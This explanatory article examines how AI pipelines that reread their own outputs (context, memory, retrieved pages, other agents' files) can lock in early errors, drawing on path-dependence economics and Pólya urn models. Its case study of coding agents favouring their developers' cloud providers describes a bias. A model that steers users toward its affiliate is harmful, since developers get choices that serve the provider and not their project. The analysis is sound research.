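# Self-reinforcing lock-in when AI pipelines feed their own outputs back as context

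## How AI pipelines come to read their own output

Many AI systems read text that they wrote earlier. A chatbot rereads its previous replies before writing a new one. A coding agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools) reads its notes from last week's session, and a search assistant may cite web pages that another model drafted. This can cause a failure called self-reinforcing lock-in, in which an early output shapes later outputs that seem to confirm it, and the system stays near that outcome although it could have reached another. The feedback runs through the pipeline, which is the sequence of model calls, searches and tool calls in which later steps read what earlier steps produced, and it does not change the model itself.

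### What a model does with its context

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights don't change in ordinary use. The model takes some text, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its context is all the text it uses as input for its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents, the conversation so far, and the part of its current answer it has already written.

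According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, everything a model knows is either in its weights from training or in the current context. The weights contain nothing about why a particular shop's checkout page failed last night. If the server log is in the context, the model may well get the answer right, but a mistaken explanation in the context can also make the model more likely to give that explanation.

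It may seem odd that text can alter a model's behaviour so much without altering the model. Part of the explanation is algebraic, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked it out. A typical language model is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer blends the vector (a list of numbers) for the current token with information from the rest of the context, and a second network then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, $W$. Write $A(x)$ for the attention layer's output when the token $x$ stands alone, and $A(C,x)$ for its output when the context $C$ comes before it. The block computes $W A(C,x)$, but dropping the context and editing the weights would give the same result:

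$$W A(C,x) = (W + \Delta W)\,A(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^{T}}{\|A(x)\|^{2}}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because $A(x)^{T}A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves the shift that the context caused. No computer carries out this edit, which differs from token to token. In a simplified model with weights chosen for the purpose, Dherin and colleagues found that the edit equals one step of ordinary training on the examples in the context. So a page of text can affect a model somewhat as a little training would, but the effect is gone on the next call unless the text is included again.

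### Why designers bring it back

OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". A developer who wants a conversation therefore has to send the model's earlier replies back with the next request, or use a service that does so. Continuity between sessions takes more work. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical debugging assistant without memory that relearns the layout of the same code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

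Cost is another reason for pipelines to reuse their own output. Every turn resends the whole context at the user's expense, so a three-line lesson costs much less to include than the long log it came from. A more ambitious reason is to learn without retraining. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes agents that store experience from their own runs and reuse it in later tasks while the weights stay fixed. This suits the many companies that rent a model and cannot retrain it. It can also improve results. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot agents write and review code, reported that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not.

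In the pipelines described here, the model's weights stay fixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) that each step reads only a few records from a store, so which records happen to be drawn can greatly affect a single run. Retraining a model on its own output, by contrast, changes the weights and averages over a whole corpus of generated text.

### Four routes back into the context

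The most direct way a model comes to read its own output is through the earlier turns of a single conversation or task. The application usually sends back nearly everything the model wrote, including its replies, its requests to tools and, on recent Claude models, the reasoning it produced before replying. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and long agent runs do reach such limits. The application may then drop the oldest turns, or it may ask the model to summarise the conversation and replace the original with the summary. After a summary, the model works from its own description of what it wrote. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which might survive the first summary but be missing by the third.

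Agent memory, which lasts longer, is a store outside the model where an agent writes records or lessons and retrieves some of them for later tasks. Retrieval is usually by similarity. A second, smaller model turns each stored text and the new task into vectors, and the few texts whose vectors are closest to the task's go into the context. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied one agent that retrieves four past tasks to answer clinicians' questions about health records and another that retrieves three to classify network attacks.

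The agent can write a raw record of a run, with the task, the actions and the outcome, or a lesson, which is a rule, summary or skill inferred from such records. A raw record preserves what happened, including any mistakes, while a lesson can also be wrong about which details mattered and where else they will apply. Some systems rewrite their lessons as new experience comes in, and *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) points out that each update works on the products of earlier updates.

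Du sorts memory systems by what controls storage and retrieval: fixed rules, the model itself through tool calls, or a model trained specifically to manage its memory. GitHub combines the first two. Its agents store a memory when they come across something likely to be useful later, and a rule loads the code repository's most recent memories at the start of each session. Anthropic's coding agent also follows a fixed rule when it starts, loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes to itself, whichever limit comes first.

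How long memories last varies widely. The facts that users save with the cloud-repair agent in Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* stay until somebody deletes them. Copilot's memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). But when an agent has checked a memory against the code and found it useful, GitHub prompts the agent to store it again with a new date, so a memory in regular use can presumably last longer than 28 days.

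A third route is through documents that nobody wrote for the agent. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Du traces to a 2020 system, the pipeline searches a collection of documents, places the best matches in the context and has the model answer from them. The collection may be a company's internal wiki or the whole web. Search ranking mostly determines which documents are selected, and a page keeps its influence as long as it stays online and indexed.

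Such collections now contain a lot of model-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and a detection tool classed about 16% of the sources these systems cited as AI-generated. These figures make it likely that a pipeline searching the open web will read some model's output, though they don't imply that the pages are wrong or that a model often reads its own output.

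The remaining route is through other agents, which leave behind choices such as a file format, a naming rule, a plan or a finished piece of work. In an example from GitHub, a reviewing agent notes how a project formats its log files, a coding agent applies the same format to a new service, and a third agent relies on it to find the right log. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that divides a job among specialists, who work simultaneously on shared files. The lead agent or the workspace's designer mostly decides which agents read what. A recorded choice lasts as long as the shared store, which may be one afternoon or the life of a project.

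This still counts as a pipeline reading its own output, often in a strict sense, because the agents may all run on the same model and share its blind spots. Anthropic's system also includes a scheduled process, "dreaming", that reviews past sessions for patterns such as "workflows that agents converge on" and uses them to update the shared memory. Agreement among ten agents is good evidence for a workflow if they arrived at it separately, but if nine of them had read the first one's notes, it may carry little more information than one agent's choice. Evidence needs to be independent, meaning that its errors are not correlated with those already in the context or memory.

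### One wrong lesson and three tickets

Suppose an online shop has a maintenance agent that handles fault reports, called tickets. After each ticket, the agent writes a lesson into its memory. Before the next ticket, it reads three past lessons, or all of them if there are fewer. Microsoft offers an agent with roughly this design. Its *Memory & Knowledge* page says the agent waits until a conversation has been quiet for 30 minutes, then stores the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and the ones that didn't. When a fault comes up later, past sessions on the same resource appear first.

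The program that serves the invented shop's pages leaks memory. After some days it stalls, and customers' requests time out. Restarting the program fixes this for a while.

Ticket 1 reports timeouts at checkout. The shop's program has stalled and is holding database connections open, which slows database queries. The agent, whose memory is empty, searches the logs, finds slow queries from the same hour and concludes that the database is overloaded. It restarts the database, and the restart procedure also restarts the shop's program so that it can reconnect. Restarting the program releases the held connections, and the timeouts stop. The agent then records its first lesson, that checkout timeouts come from database overload and should be fixed by restarting the database. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this step the "Self-Confirmation Trap", in which an agent makes an error during a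 task and then stores a lesson that treats the error as correct.

Ticket 2 comes five days later, when the leak has filled the server's memory again. This time the first lesson is in the context, and the agent goes straight to the database. It finds slow queries, as before, and never looks at the server's memory. It restarts the database and the timeouts stop. The second lesson records another case of database overload, resolved the same way.

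The ticket never tested the diagnosis, so the second lesson does not confirm it, though it appears to. Slow queries and a recovery after the restart are equally likely whether the database is overloaded or the program is leaking memory, so observing them should not change the odds between the two explanations. Deleting the first lesson would no longer remove the error, because the second lesson now contains it too. A faulty rule shapes a run, and the agent then infers the same fault again from the record of that run, a cycle that Wang and colleagues call "error reproduction".

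Ticket 3 has a different cause. The company that processes the shop's card payments has an outage, and checkout requests time out waiting for it. The agent reads two lessons that agree, finds a slow query (a busy database nearly always has one) and restarts the database. Ten minutes later the payment company recovers by itself. The agent credits the restart and writes a third lesson to the same effect. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines this kind of case, in which a model writes a lasting lesson from a run whose outcome was due to chance, and a later session reads it.

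When ticket 4 arrives, all three lessons in the context name the database, and there is still no independent evidence against it.

Engineers are drawn to the same kind of theory. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes a customer's application that had slowed down badly, and a rise in one type of datastore query seemed to explain it. The engineers gave up that theory when they noticed that images, which did not come from the datastore, had slowed down too. Moving the application to more powerful machines eased the problem before anyone knew the cause. The application turned out to be checking thousands of unneeded access-control entries on every request. The maintenance agent could have run the same test at ticket 2 by timing a page that does not use the database.

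An agent with a stored lesson can still run such a test. In a worked example from Microsoft, the agent checks a recent software release and rejects it as the cause of a fault, then looks at live measurements and settles on an overloaded database. But the rival explanations have to predict different results for the check, and the shop's database would look busy under either of them. A lesson also affects which checks the agent runs first and how soon it stops. Microsoft lists this as a benefit because a stored root cause lets the agent get to likely causes faster, and it is a benefit when the lesson is correct. If the agent had happened to open the server's memory graph before the query log at ticket 1, it would have recorded the leak as the cause in its first lesson, and ticket 2 would have added a second correct lesson in much the same way.

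## What lock-in means and how to test for it

Much of the vocabulary of lock-in comes from economists who asked in the 1980s whether small accidents could decide which technology displaces its rivals. An example of such a small accident is which log the shop's agent opened first.

### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. Its example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout now known as QWERTY.

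At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival designs without typebars didn't need a layout that prevented jams, and some of them used one whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rivals began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people who knew its layout. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY machines more attractive to buy, and each new machine made QWERTY training more attractive. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

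QWERTY's history could be path-dependent even if the layout is good, and people still argue about whether the layout is bad. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call the case "highly problematic", and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, hold that David's article left many readers with two misconceptions.

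### Arthur's two kinds of adopter

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, put the mechanism into a model simple enough to solve. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters of two types. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types naturally prefer B. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because experience improves the design. If $n_A$ people have already adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, the next adopter's payoffs are:

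| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type ($a_R > b_R$) | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type ($b_S > a_S$) | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Adopters of two types arrive one at a time, and each arrival is equally likely to be of either type. They choose whichever technology offers them the higher return at that moment and keep it. An outside observer knows everything except the order of arrivals, which represents all the small accidents of history.

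Everything then depends on A's lead, $d = n_A - n_B$. Comparing the two payoffs in each row gives the points at which people abandon their natural preference:

$$\text{S-types choose A when } d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}, \qquad \text{R-types choose B when } d < -\frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

Suppose each type values its favourite 2.5 points above the alternative, and each past adoption adds one point. While neither technology leads by more than two, R-types choose A, S-types choose B, and each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead one step towards A or B. Once A leads by three, an S-type gains three points from A's popularity and gives up only 2.5, so S-types choose A as well. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. On average, it takes nine adopters for one technology to get three ahead, and each wins half the time.

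A stronger preference shifts the odds. If R-types preferred A by 5.5 points instead, they would keep choosing it until B led by six. The start would then be six steps from B's threshold, with nine steps between the two thresholds, so A would win two times in three. The order of arrivals would still decide which one won in any particular case.

Arthur compares this with markets in which popularity doesn't change a technology's payoff, or lowers it, as when hydroelectric power uses up the good dam sites. In those markets, the shares approach half and half for almost any order in which adopters arrive. When payoffs rise with adoption, the same starting point can lead to different winners depending on that order. Once one technology has won, a small subsidy to the loser has no effect because the gap keeps widening. But both technologies may survive if the benefits of further adoption run out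 at some point.

Arthur's model applies fairly directly to a pipeline. Each new task is an adopter, rival diagnoses or tools are the competing technologies, and the records in the context or memory are the past adoptions. An important difference is that in Arthur's market, the leading technology becomes more useful as people adopt it. The shop's third lesson about database overload made the agent more likely to restart the database, but it didn't make restarting a better repair.

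### When the outcome is an error

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events can have lasting effects, but they object to concluding from this that markets get stuck with mistakes. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life, and neither side is better. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time that it would. In the third degree, which is the only one that involves a remediable error, people failed to get a better outcome that was both knowable and reachable.

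Liebowitz and Margolis test the idea of remediable error on a payoff table that Arthur published in 1989. The first adopter would get 10 from technology A or 4 from B, so A takes the lead and keeps it, although B would yield more if enough people adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis ask who would know these payoffs. If nobody does, choosing A was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If somebody does, that person can make money by buying the rights to B and paying early adopters to choose it. They recast the two technologies as two towns competing for 100 firms. The landowner in the better town could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms, against 1,450 in the other. So a remediable error requires someone who knows enough to do better but does nothing, which they think is rare.

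Their historical example is the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Betamax lost its early lead because buyers cared about recording time.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the three degrees grade outcomes by their efficiency and so do not distinguish path-dependent processes from others. He uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system has entered a region it cannot leave without outside force. That region may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets. He also points out that even if escape now costs more than it is worth, people might have avoided that cost by choosing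 differently earlier.

David is right about how to define lock-in, and Liebowitz and Margolis supply a good standard for blame. Path dependence means the outcome depends on the order or content of early events. Lock-in is path dependence that lasts, where another outcome was reachable from the same start. Deciding whether that outcome is a remediable error also requires judging what was knowable and reachable at the time.

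The shop's agent made a remediable error in its diagnosis at ticket 2, because it could have opened the server's memory graph in seconds. If the server had kept no record of its memory use, the same diagnosis would have been bad luck. If the agent had picked one of two equally good formats for its log files and stuck to it, there would be nothing to correct. The argument that somebody will profit from fixing a mistake is weaker here than in a market, because no speculator is watching an agent's memory for errors, and perhaps nobody will look unless the operator does. But replacing a wrong lesson takes much less work than retraining a nation's typists.

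### Four things that look like lock-in

A long run can contain many mistakes without any feedback. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete only 36% of 20-step tasks without a mistake. Independence means that the chance of a mistake at step 15 is the same whether step 3 went well or badly.

Feedback can also make a pipeline worse without locking it in. Suppose an agent's error rate is 5% with a clean context, plus half the share of errors in its recent context. The rate settles at 10%, since 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. A run whose context starts with nothing but errors has an initial error rate of 55%, which falls to the same 10%. The feedback doubles the error rate, but the long-run rate doesn't depend on how the run started.

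Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separates processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long-run pattern. In one of Page's examples, choosing either of two options makes that option more likely to be chosen again, but one gains so much more from each choice that it takes over regardless of the early choices. So evidence that a pipeline reinforces its own choices is not enough to show that its early choices determine where it ends up.

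Slow recovery is harder to recognise. If a memory starts with 200 wrong records and an agent adds only correct ones, one per task, two thirds of the records are still wrong after 100 tasks. An experimenter who stops there may conclude that the damage is permanent, but after 1,800 tasks the share is down to 10%. Page similarly notes that some processes have a single long-run pattern but take so long to reach it that the prediction is useless. In a project that ends after 100 tasks, slow recovery and true lock-in look much the same, but they call for different decisions because waiting will eventually repair only the slow case.

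Finally, a pipeline may settle on one answer because the answer is correct. If an agent finds the memory leak, sees it five more times and stops considering other causes, its growing confidence is reasonable. The sign is that the agent would also have found the leak after a bad start, because new evidence kept pointing to it.

### Two tests

Arthur's comparison of two histories from the same start suggests testing for lock-in with replicate runs. These are repeated runs of the pipeline with the same model, instructions, tasks and initial memory, so that they differ only by chance. The test is whether they end in different places. Music Lab, an online experiment, did this with human listeners, using parallel copies of a music site.

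Runs will differ somewhat by chance, so the result needs a baseline. Suppose each run has 50 tickets and the agent blames the database for half of all tickets across runs. If its decisions were independent, about 95% of runs would blame the database for between 36% and 64% of their tickets. If half the runs blame it for nearly every ticket and the other half for almost none, decisions within a run depend on one another. The runs also have to be long enough to show whether the gap between them is closing.

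However, replicate runs can miss a problem. If the agent always opens the query log first, it will blame the database in every run, so the runs will agree even though the conclusion is wrong. When runs do diverge, they don't show which early event caused the difference.

The second test is to replace the early history and see whether the later outcome changes. The experimenter makes two copies of the shop's memory after ticket 1, replaces the lesson about database overload in one copy with a lesson about the leak, and runs the same later tickets with each. A third copy, with the original lesson reworded but not changed in meaning, shows how much difference editing alone makes. Researchers have used this kind of edit to study a model's own errors within a single long task.

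The replacement is necessary because early and late behaviour can match for reasons other than lock-in. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people. Phrasing that a person used in early requests recurred 5 to 50 times more often later. An early habit may have caused this, but people with a consistent writing style would repeat their phrasing anyway, and Zhu and colleagues say their data cannot settle causation.

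Applied together, the tests separate lock-in from its look-alikes:

| | Replicate runs from one start | After replacing the early history |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Runs settle in different places and stay apart | The later outcome changes and stays changed |
| Independent errors | Runs differ only as much as chance predicts | Later error rates stay the same |
| Feedback to one level | Runs end near the same raised error rate | The effect fades |
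| Slow recovery | Any gap between runs narrows, perhaps very slowly | The effect fades, perhaps very slowly |
| Justified convergence | Runs arrive at the correct answer | The pipeline returns to the correct answer |

Economic historians can't run most of these tests, because they can't rerun history with, for example, a different keyboard layout in the 1890s. Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, urged their field to rely less on historical case studies and more on simulations, experiments and counterfactuals. Someone who runs an AI pipeline can often copy its memory and start again in an afternoon.

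### A coding agent's first choice of provider

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder case than the shop's. It examines which company's services coding agents build into software. For example, a program that sends messages can use cloud services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or several other companies. Many language models come from companies that sell such services or have close ties to one that does.

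Catal and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each asking an agent for ten files of Python code. Four files perform the main job, such as sending and receiving messages. Two contain helper code. The last four do related jobs that could use any provider, such as summarising the messages, checking them for unsafe content, translating them and storing them. Ten models ran every scenario five times under each of two kinds of prompt, for a total of 2,000 runs. Seven of the models had ties to a provider, and the other three served as a comparison.

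The researchers then took the runs whose first file used the model's affiliated provider and measured the share of the last four files that also used it, splitting the credit when a file used more than one provider.

| Model (affiliated provider) | Runs whose first file used that provider | That provider's share of the last four files in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 149 of 197 | 90.3% |
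| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 109 of 193 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 102 of 195 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Microsoft/OpenAI) | 81 of 198 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (Microsoft/OpenAI) | 54 of 198 | 58.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 9 of 198 | 77.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 7 of 162 | 14.3% |

Catal and colleagues call this "cascade lock-in". They argue that a single task's needs cannot fully explain it, because the later files do different jobs. They also caution that they measured what the agents wrote, not why they wrote it.

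The 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is hard to interpret without knowing Google's share of the later files when the first file used another provider, which the study does not report. If that share were also about 90%, the first file would have made no difference.

Qwen 3.6 Plus seems to offer stronger evidence of lock-in, because it rarely chose Alibaba but mostly stayed with it once it had. But this rests on nine runs, and the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 100%. The type of prompt may matter too. In the four main files, Qwen chose Alibaba no more often than the comparison models did under the plain prompt, but 6.5 percentage points more often than they did under the prompt that listed suitable services for each group of files. The list could have influenced the choices in the first file and the later ones separately.

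An agent could also decide to build everything on Google's cloud before it writes any code, because the prompt names all ten files at the outset. The first file would then reflect that plan rather than cause the later choices.

Each scenario was run five times, so the data could show whether the same start leads to different providers. The published persistence figures hide this because they combine all the scenarios. A model that always began with Google in 15 of the 20 scenarios and never in the other five would begin with Google in 75% of runs, almost exactly the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even if repeats of the same scenario never diverged.

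The evidence that the persistence is a habit is stronger than the evidence that it is an error or reasonable consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the four main files 39.2 percentage points more often than the comparison models did. Choices also depended on the order of the options, which has no bearing on quality. In a follow-up with four of the affiliated models, agents chose the affiliated provider 67.3% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 30.2% when it came last. A leaning that comes from training would affect early and late files alike, even if the early files had no influence on the late ones.

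Consistency also has benefits. A project that uses one provider needs only one account, one set of passwords and one bill, and many human engineers would choose the same way. Here, as in Arthur's market, earlier choices may raise the value of matching them. Calling the result an error would require evidence that another provider's translation service, for example, was better or cheaper for the project even after counting the trouble of a second account. The study compares how often agents chose each provider but does not measure which choice would have served the developer best.

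An experimenter could settle much of this by letting an agent finish the first file, replacing it with an equivalent file that uses another provider, and having the agent write the rest. If the later files still used Google, the likely explanation would be habit or a prior plan. If they switched to the new provider, the first file would have influenced their choice of provider. The experimenter could then remove the reason for consistency by telling the agent that a different team, with its own accounts, will run each later file. If the agent still matched the first file, it would be copying a choice for no good reason.

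## Urn models of early advantage

In Arthur's market, a lead has no effect until it reaches a threshold, and then it determines every later choice. Feedback in a pipeline is usually more gradual. An agent with four wrong notes out of ten in memory is more likely to write another than an agent with two, but neither is certain to. Mathematicians study this kind of feedback with urns, imaginary containers of coloured balls in which the colours already present affect the colour of the next ball added. Here the balls stand for notes in an agent's memory (raw records or lessons), and the two colours for rival diagnoses, or for right and wrong.

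### Pólya's urn

The simplest urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour and repeats. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, dates the model to 1923 and says Pólya used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red two times in three. After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after $n$ draws, every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. Over a long run, the share of red settles near a value that differs from run to run and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One run may settle near 12% red and another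 near 71%, although both started with one red ball and one black.

Early draws matter most because each new ball is a smaller part of a fuller urn. The first draw moves the share of red from 50% to 67% or 33%. By the hundredth draw the urn holds 101 balls, and one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. On average, later draws neither enlarge nor correct an early imbalance. If a fraction $x$ of $n$ balls is red, the expected number of reds after the next draw is $nx + x$ out of $n + 1$, which is still a fraction $x$.

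The variance of the share (its average squared distance from one half) measures how much of the outcome is settled by a given point:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_n) = \frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{n}{n+2}$$

Here $X_n$ is the share of red after $n$ draws, and its variance approaches 1/12 as $n$ grows. The first draw contributes a third of that limit, the first ten draws together contribute 83%, and the first hundred contribute 98%.

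This is hard to detect from data because the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many reds it contains, not on their order. The draws therefore look exactly like tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss, and an observer who sees only the colours can't tell the two apart, however many runs there are. In the urn, changing the first ball from red to black lowers the expected final share of red by a third, and changing the thousandth lowers it by about a thousandth, whereas changing a recorded coin toss has no effect on later tosses.

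The same difficulty arises with the coding agents that stayed with one cloud provider, because an agent could have planned its provider in advance, like the coin, or copied its first file, like the urn.

The coin also connects the urn to language models. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and has seen $h$ heads in $t$ flips should give the next head a probability of $(1+h)/(2+t)$, which is also the share of red in Pólya's urn after $h$ red draws out of $t$. If a model predicted this well, and a program sampled each flip from the model's probabilities and added it to the context as though a coin had landed that way, the pipeline would be Pólya's urn. Its output would settle at some steady rate of heads, and the context would seem to contain excellent evidence for that rate, although there was never a coin. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, also equates an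 ideal predictor with the urn, and treats how closely a trained network matches the ideal predictor as a separate question.

The match seems rough. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models often start with poor guesses about a coin but update them in broadly the right way. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips, one per turn, of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and predicted the next. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while those of larger models frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. These flips came from outside the model, so the experiment had no feedback loop. But if larger models overreact to their own outputs in the same way, they should settle on a single answer more readily than Pólya's urn does.

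### The drift and its equilibria

In 1980 Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalised the urn by letting the next ball be red with probability $f(x)$, where $x$ is the current share of red and $f$, called the urn function, can be almost any function. Pólya's urn has $f(x) = x$. For a model that overreacts to the current share, $f(x)$ is above $x$ when red leads and below $x$ when red trails.

If the urn holds $n$ balls, the expected change in the share is

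$$\frac{nx + f(x)}{n+1} - x \;=\; \frac{f(x) - x}{n+1} \;\approx\; \frac{f(x)-x}{n}$$

This is the drift. Its sign depends only on whether the next ball added is more or less likely to be red than a ball picked at random from the urn, and its size shrinks as the urn fills.

The drift is zero at equilibrium shares, where $f(x) = x$ and the curve of $f$ meets the diagonal. If the curve crosses from above the diagonal to below it, the equilibrium is attracting, because a share slightly below it tends to rise and a share slightly above it tends to fall. If the curve crosses from below to above, the equilibrium is repelling, because small deviations grow. When $f$ is smooth, its slope is less than 1 at an attracting equilibrium and more than 1 at a repelling one.

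For a continuous $f$, the share always settles at some equilibrium. Hill, Lane and Sudderth also proved that the share has a positive chance of settling at any attracting equilibrium it can get near. Pemantle proved that it has zero chance of settling at a repelling equilibrium so long as the draws nearby stay random, because random draws push the share off that point and the drift then carries it away. So if the share can reach two attracting equilibria from the same start, the urn locks in, and where it does so depends on chance. If there is only one equilibrium, every run ends up at the same share.

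Franchini and Balzan report in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) that Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski arrived independently at the same urn in 1983. Arthur and his colleagues allowed any number of colours and used the urn to explain market shares. If buyers choose between two equally good technologies in proportion to past sales, the shares settle at random values, as in Pólya's urn. If past sales have a more than proportional influence, one technology takes the whole market, and it can be the worse one.

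Strong reinforcement does not guarantee lock-in. In an urn studied by Friedman and later Freedman, each draw adds many balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red always approaches one half, a result Pemantle remarks that people find counterintuitive. If the current share of red is $x$, the expected share in the next batch is $(1000x + (1-x))/1001$. This equals $x$ only at one half, and its slope is 999/1001, just under 1.

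How long that takes is another matter. Near an attracting equilibrium $x^*$, the average deviation shrinks as a power of the urn's size:

$$x_n - x^* \;\approx\; (x_{m} - x^*)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1 - f'(x^*)}$$

where $m$ is the size at which the deviation was measured and $f'(x^*)$ is the slope. In the example the exponent is 2/1001. To halve a small imbalance, the urn would have to grow by a factor that takes 151 digits to write down. The theorem is correct, but for any project that ends, an early lead in this urn is permanent.

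### When popularity counts more than in proportion

A standard family of urn functions makes the strength of feedback adjustable with one number, $q$:

$$f(x) = \frac{x^q}{x^q + (1-x)^q}$$

At $q = 1$ this is Pólya's urn again. A larger $q$ exaggerates the leader's advantage and a smaller one understates it.

| $q$ | Chance that the next ball is red when 60% are red | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Half red, half black |
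| 1 | 60% | A random share that then stays put |
| 2 | 69% | One colour takes over |

The slope of $f$ at one half is $q$, so the process tends toward an even split when $q$ is below 1 and away from it when $q$ is above 1. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) use the same rule in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* to model how a population agrees on words. They mostly use $q = 2$, but concede that it is hard to argue that $q$ should exceed 1 for language.

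When $q > 1$, one colour takes over so completely that after some point the urn never gains another ball of the other colour. Herman Rubin's proof of this gives each colour its own alarm clock. A colour with $k$ balls gains another when its clock rings, after an exponentially distributed random wait that averages $1/k^q$. The chance that red's clock rings first is exactly $f(x)$, so the two clocks reproduce the urn. The average waits for one colour add up to $1 + 1/2^q + 1/3^q + \dots$. For $q = 2$ the sum is about 1.64, so that colour would gain infinitely many balls in a finite time. One colour gets there first, and the other is left with however many balls it had by then. At $q = 1$ the sum is infinite, so neither colour gains infinitely many balls in a finite time, and both keep gaining balls forever.

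With $q = 2$ and one ball of each colour, this can happen from the first draw. After a first red draw, the next is red with probability 4/5. If red keeps being drawn, the probability rises to 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is 0.54, so in 54% of runs every ball added is the colour of the first one drawn.

Quality changes the odds but doesn't always decide the winner. If red is the better option and counts double, its weight is $2x^q$. With $q = 2$, the repelling equilibrium moves from one half to one third. Red now tends to win from any share above a third, but if it starts with a low enough share, black still dominates permanently. With $q = 1$, the better option takes over from every start that includes it, as in Page's example of reinforcement without path dependence. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) covers a wider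 family of rules and finds the same range of outcomes, from monopoly to fixed or random shares.

### Reading three notes

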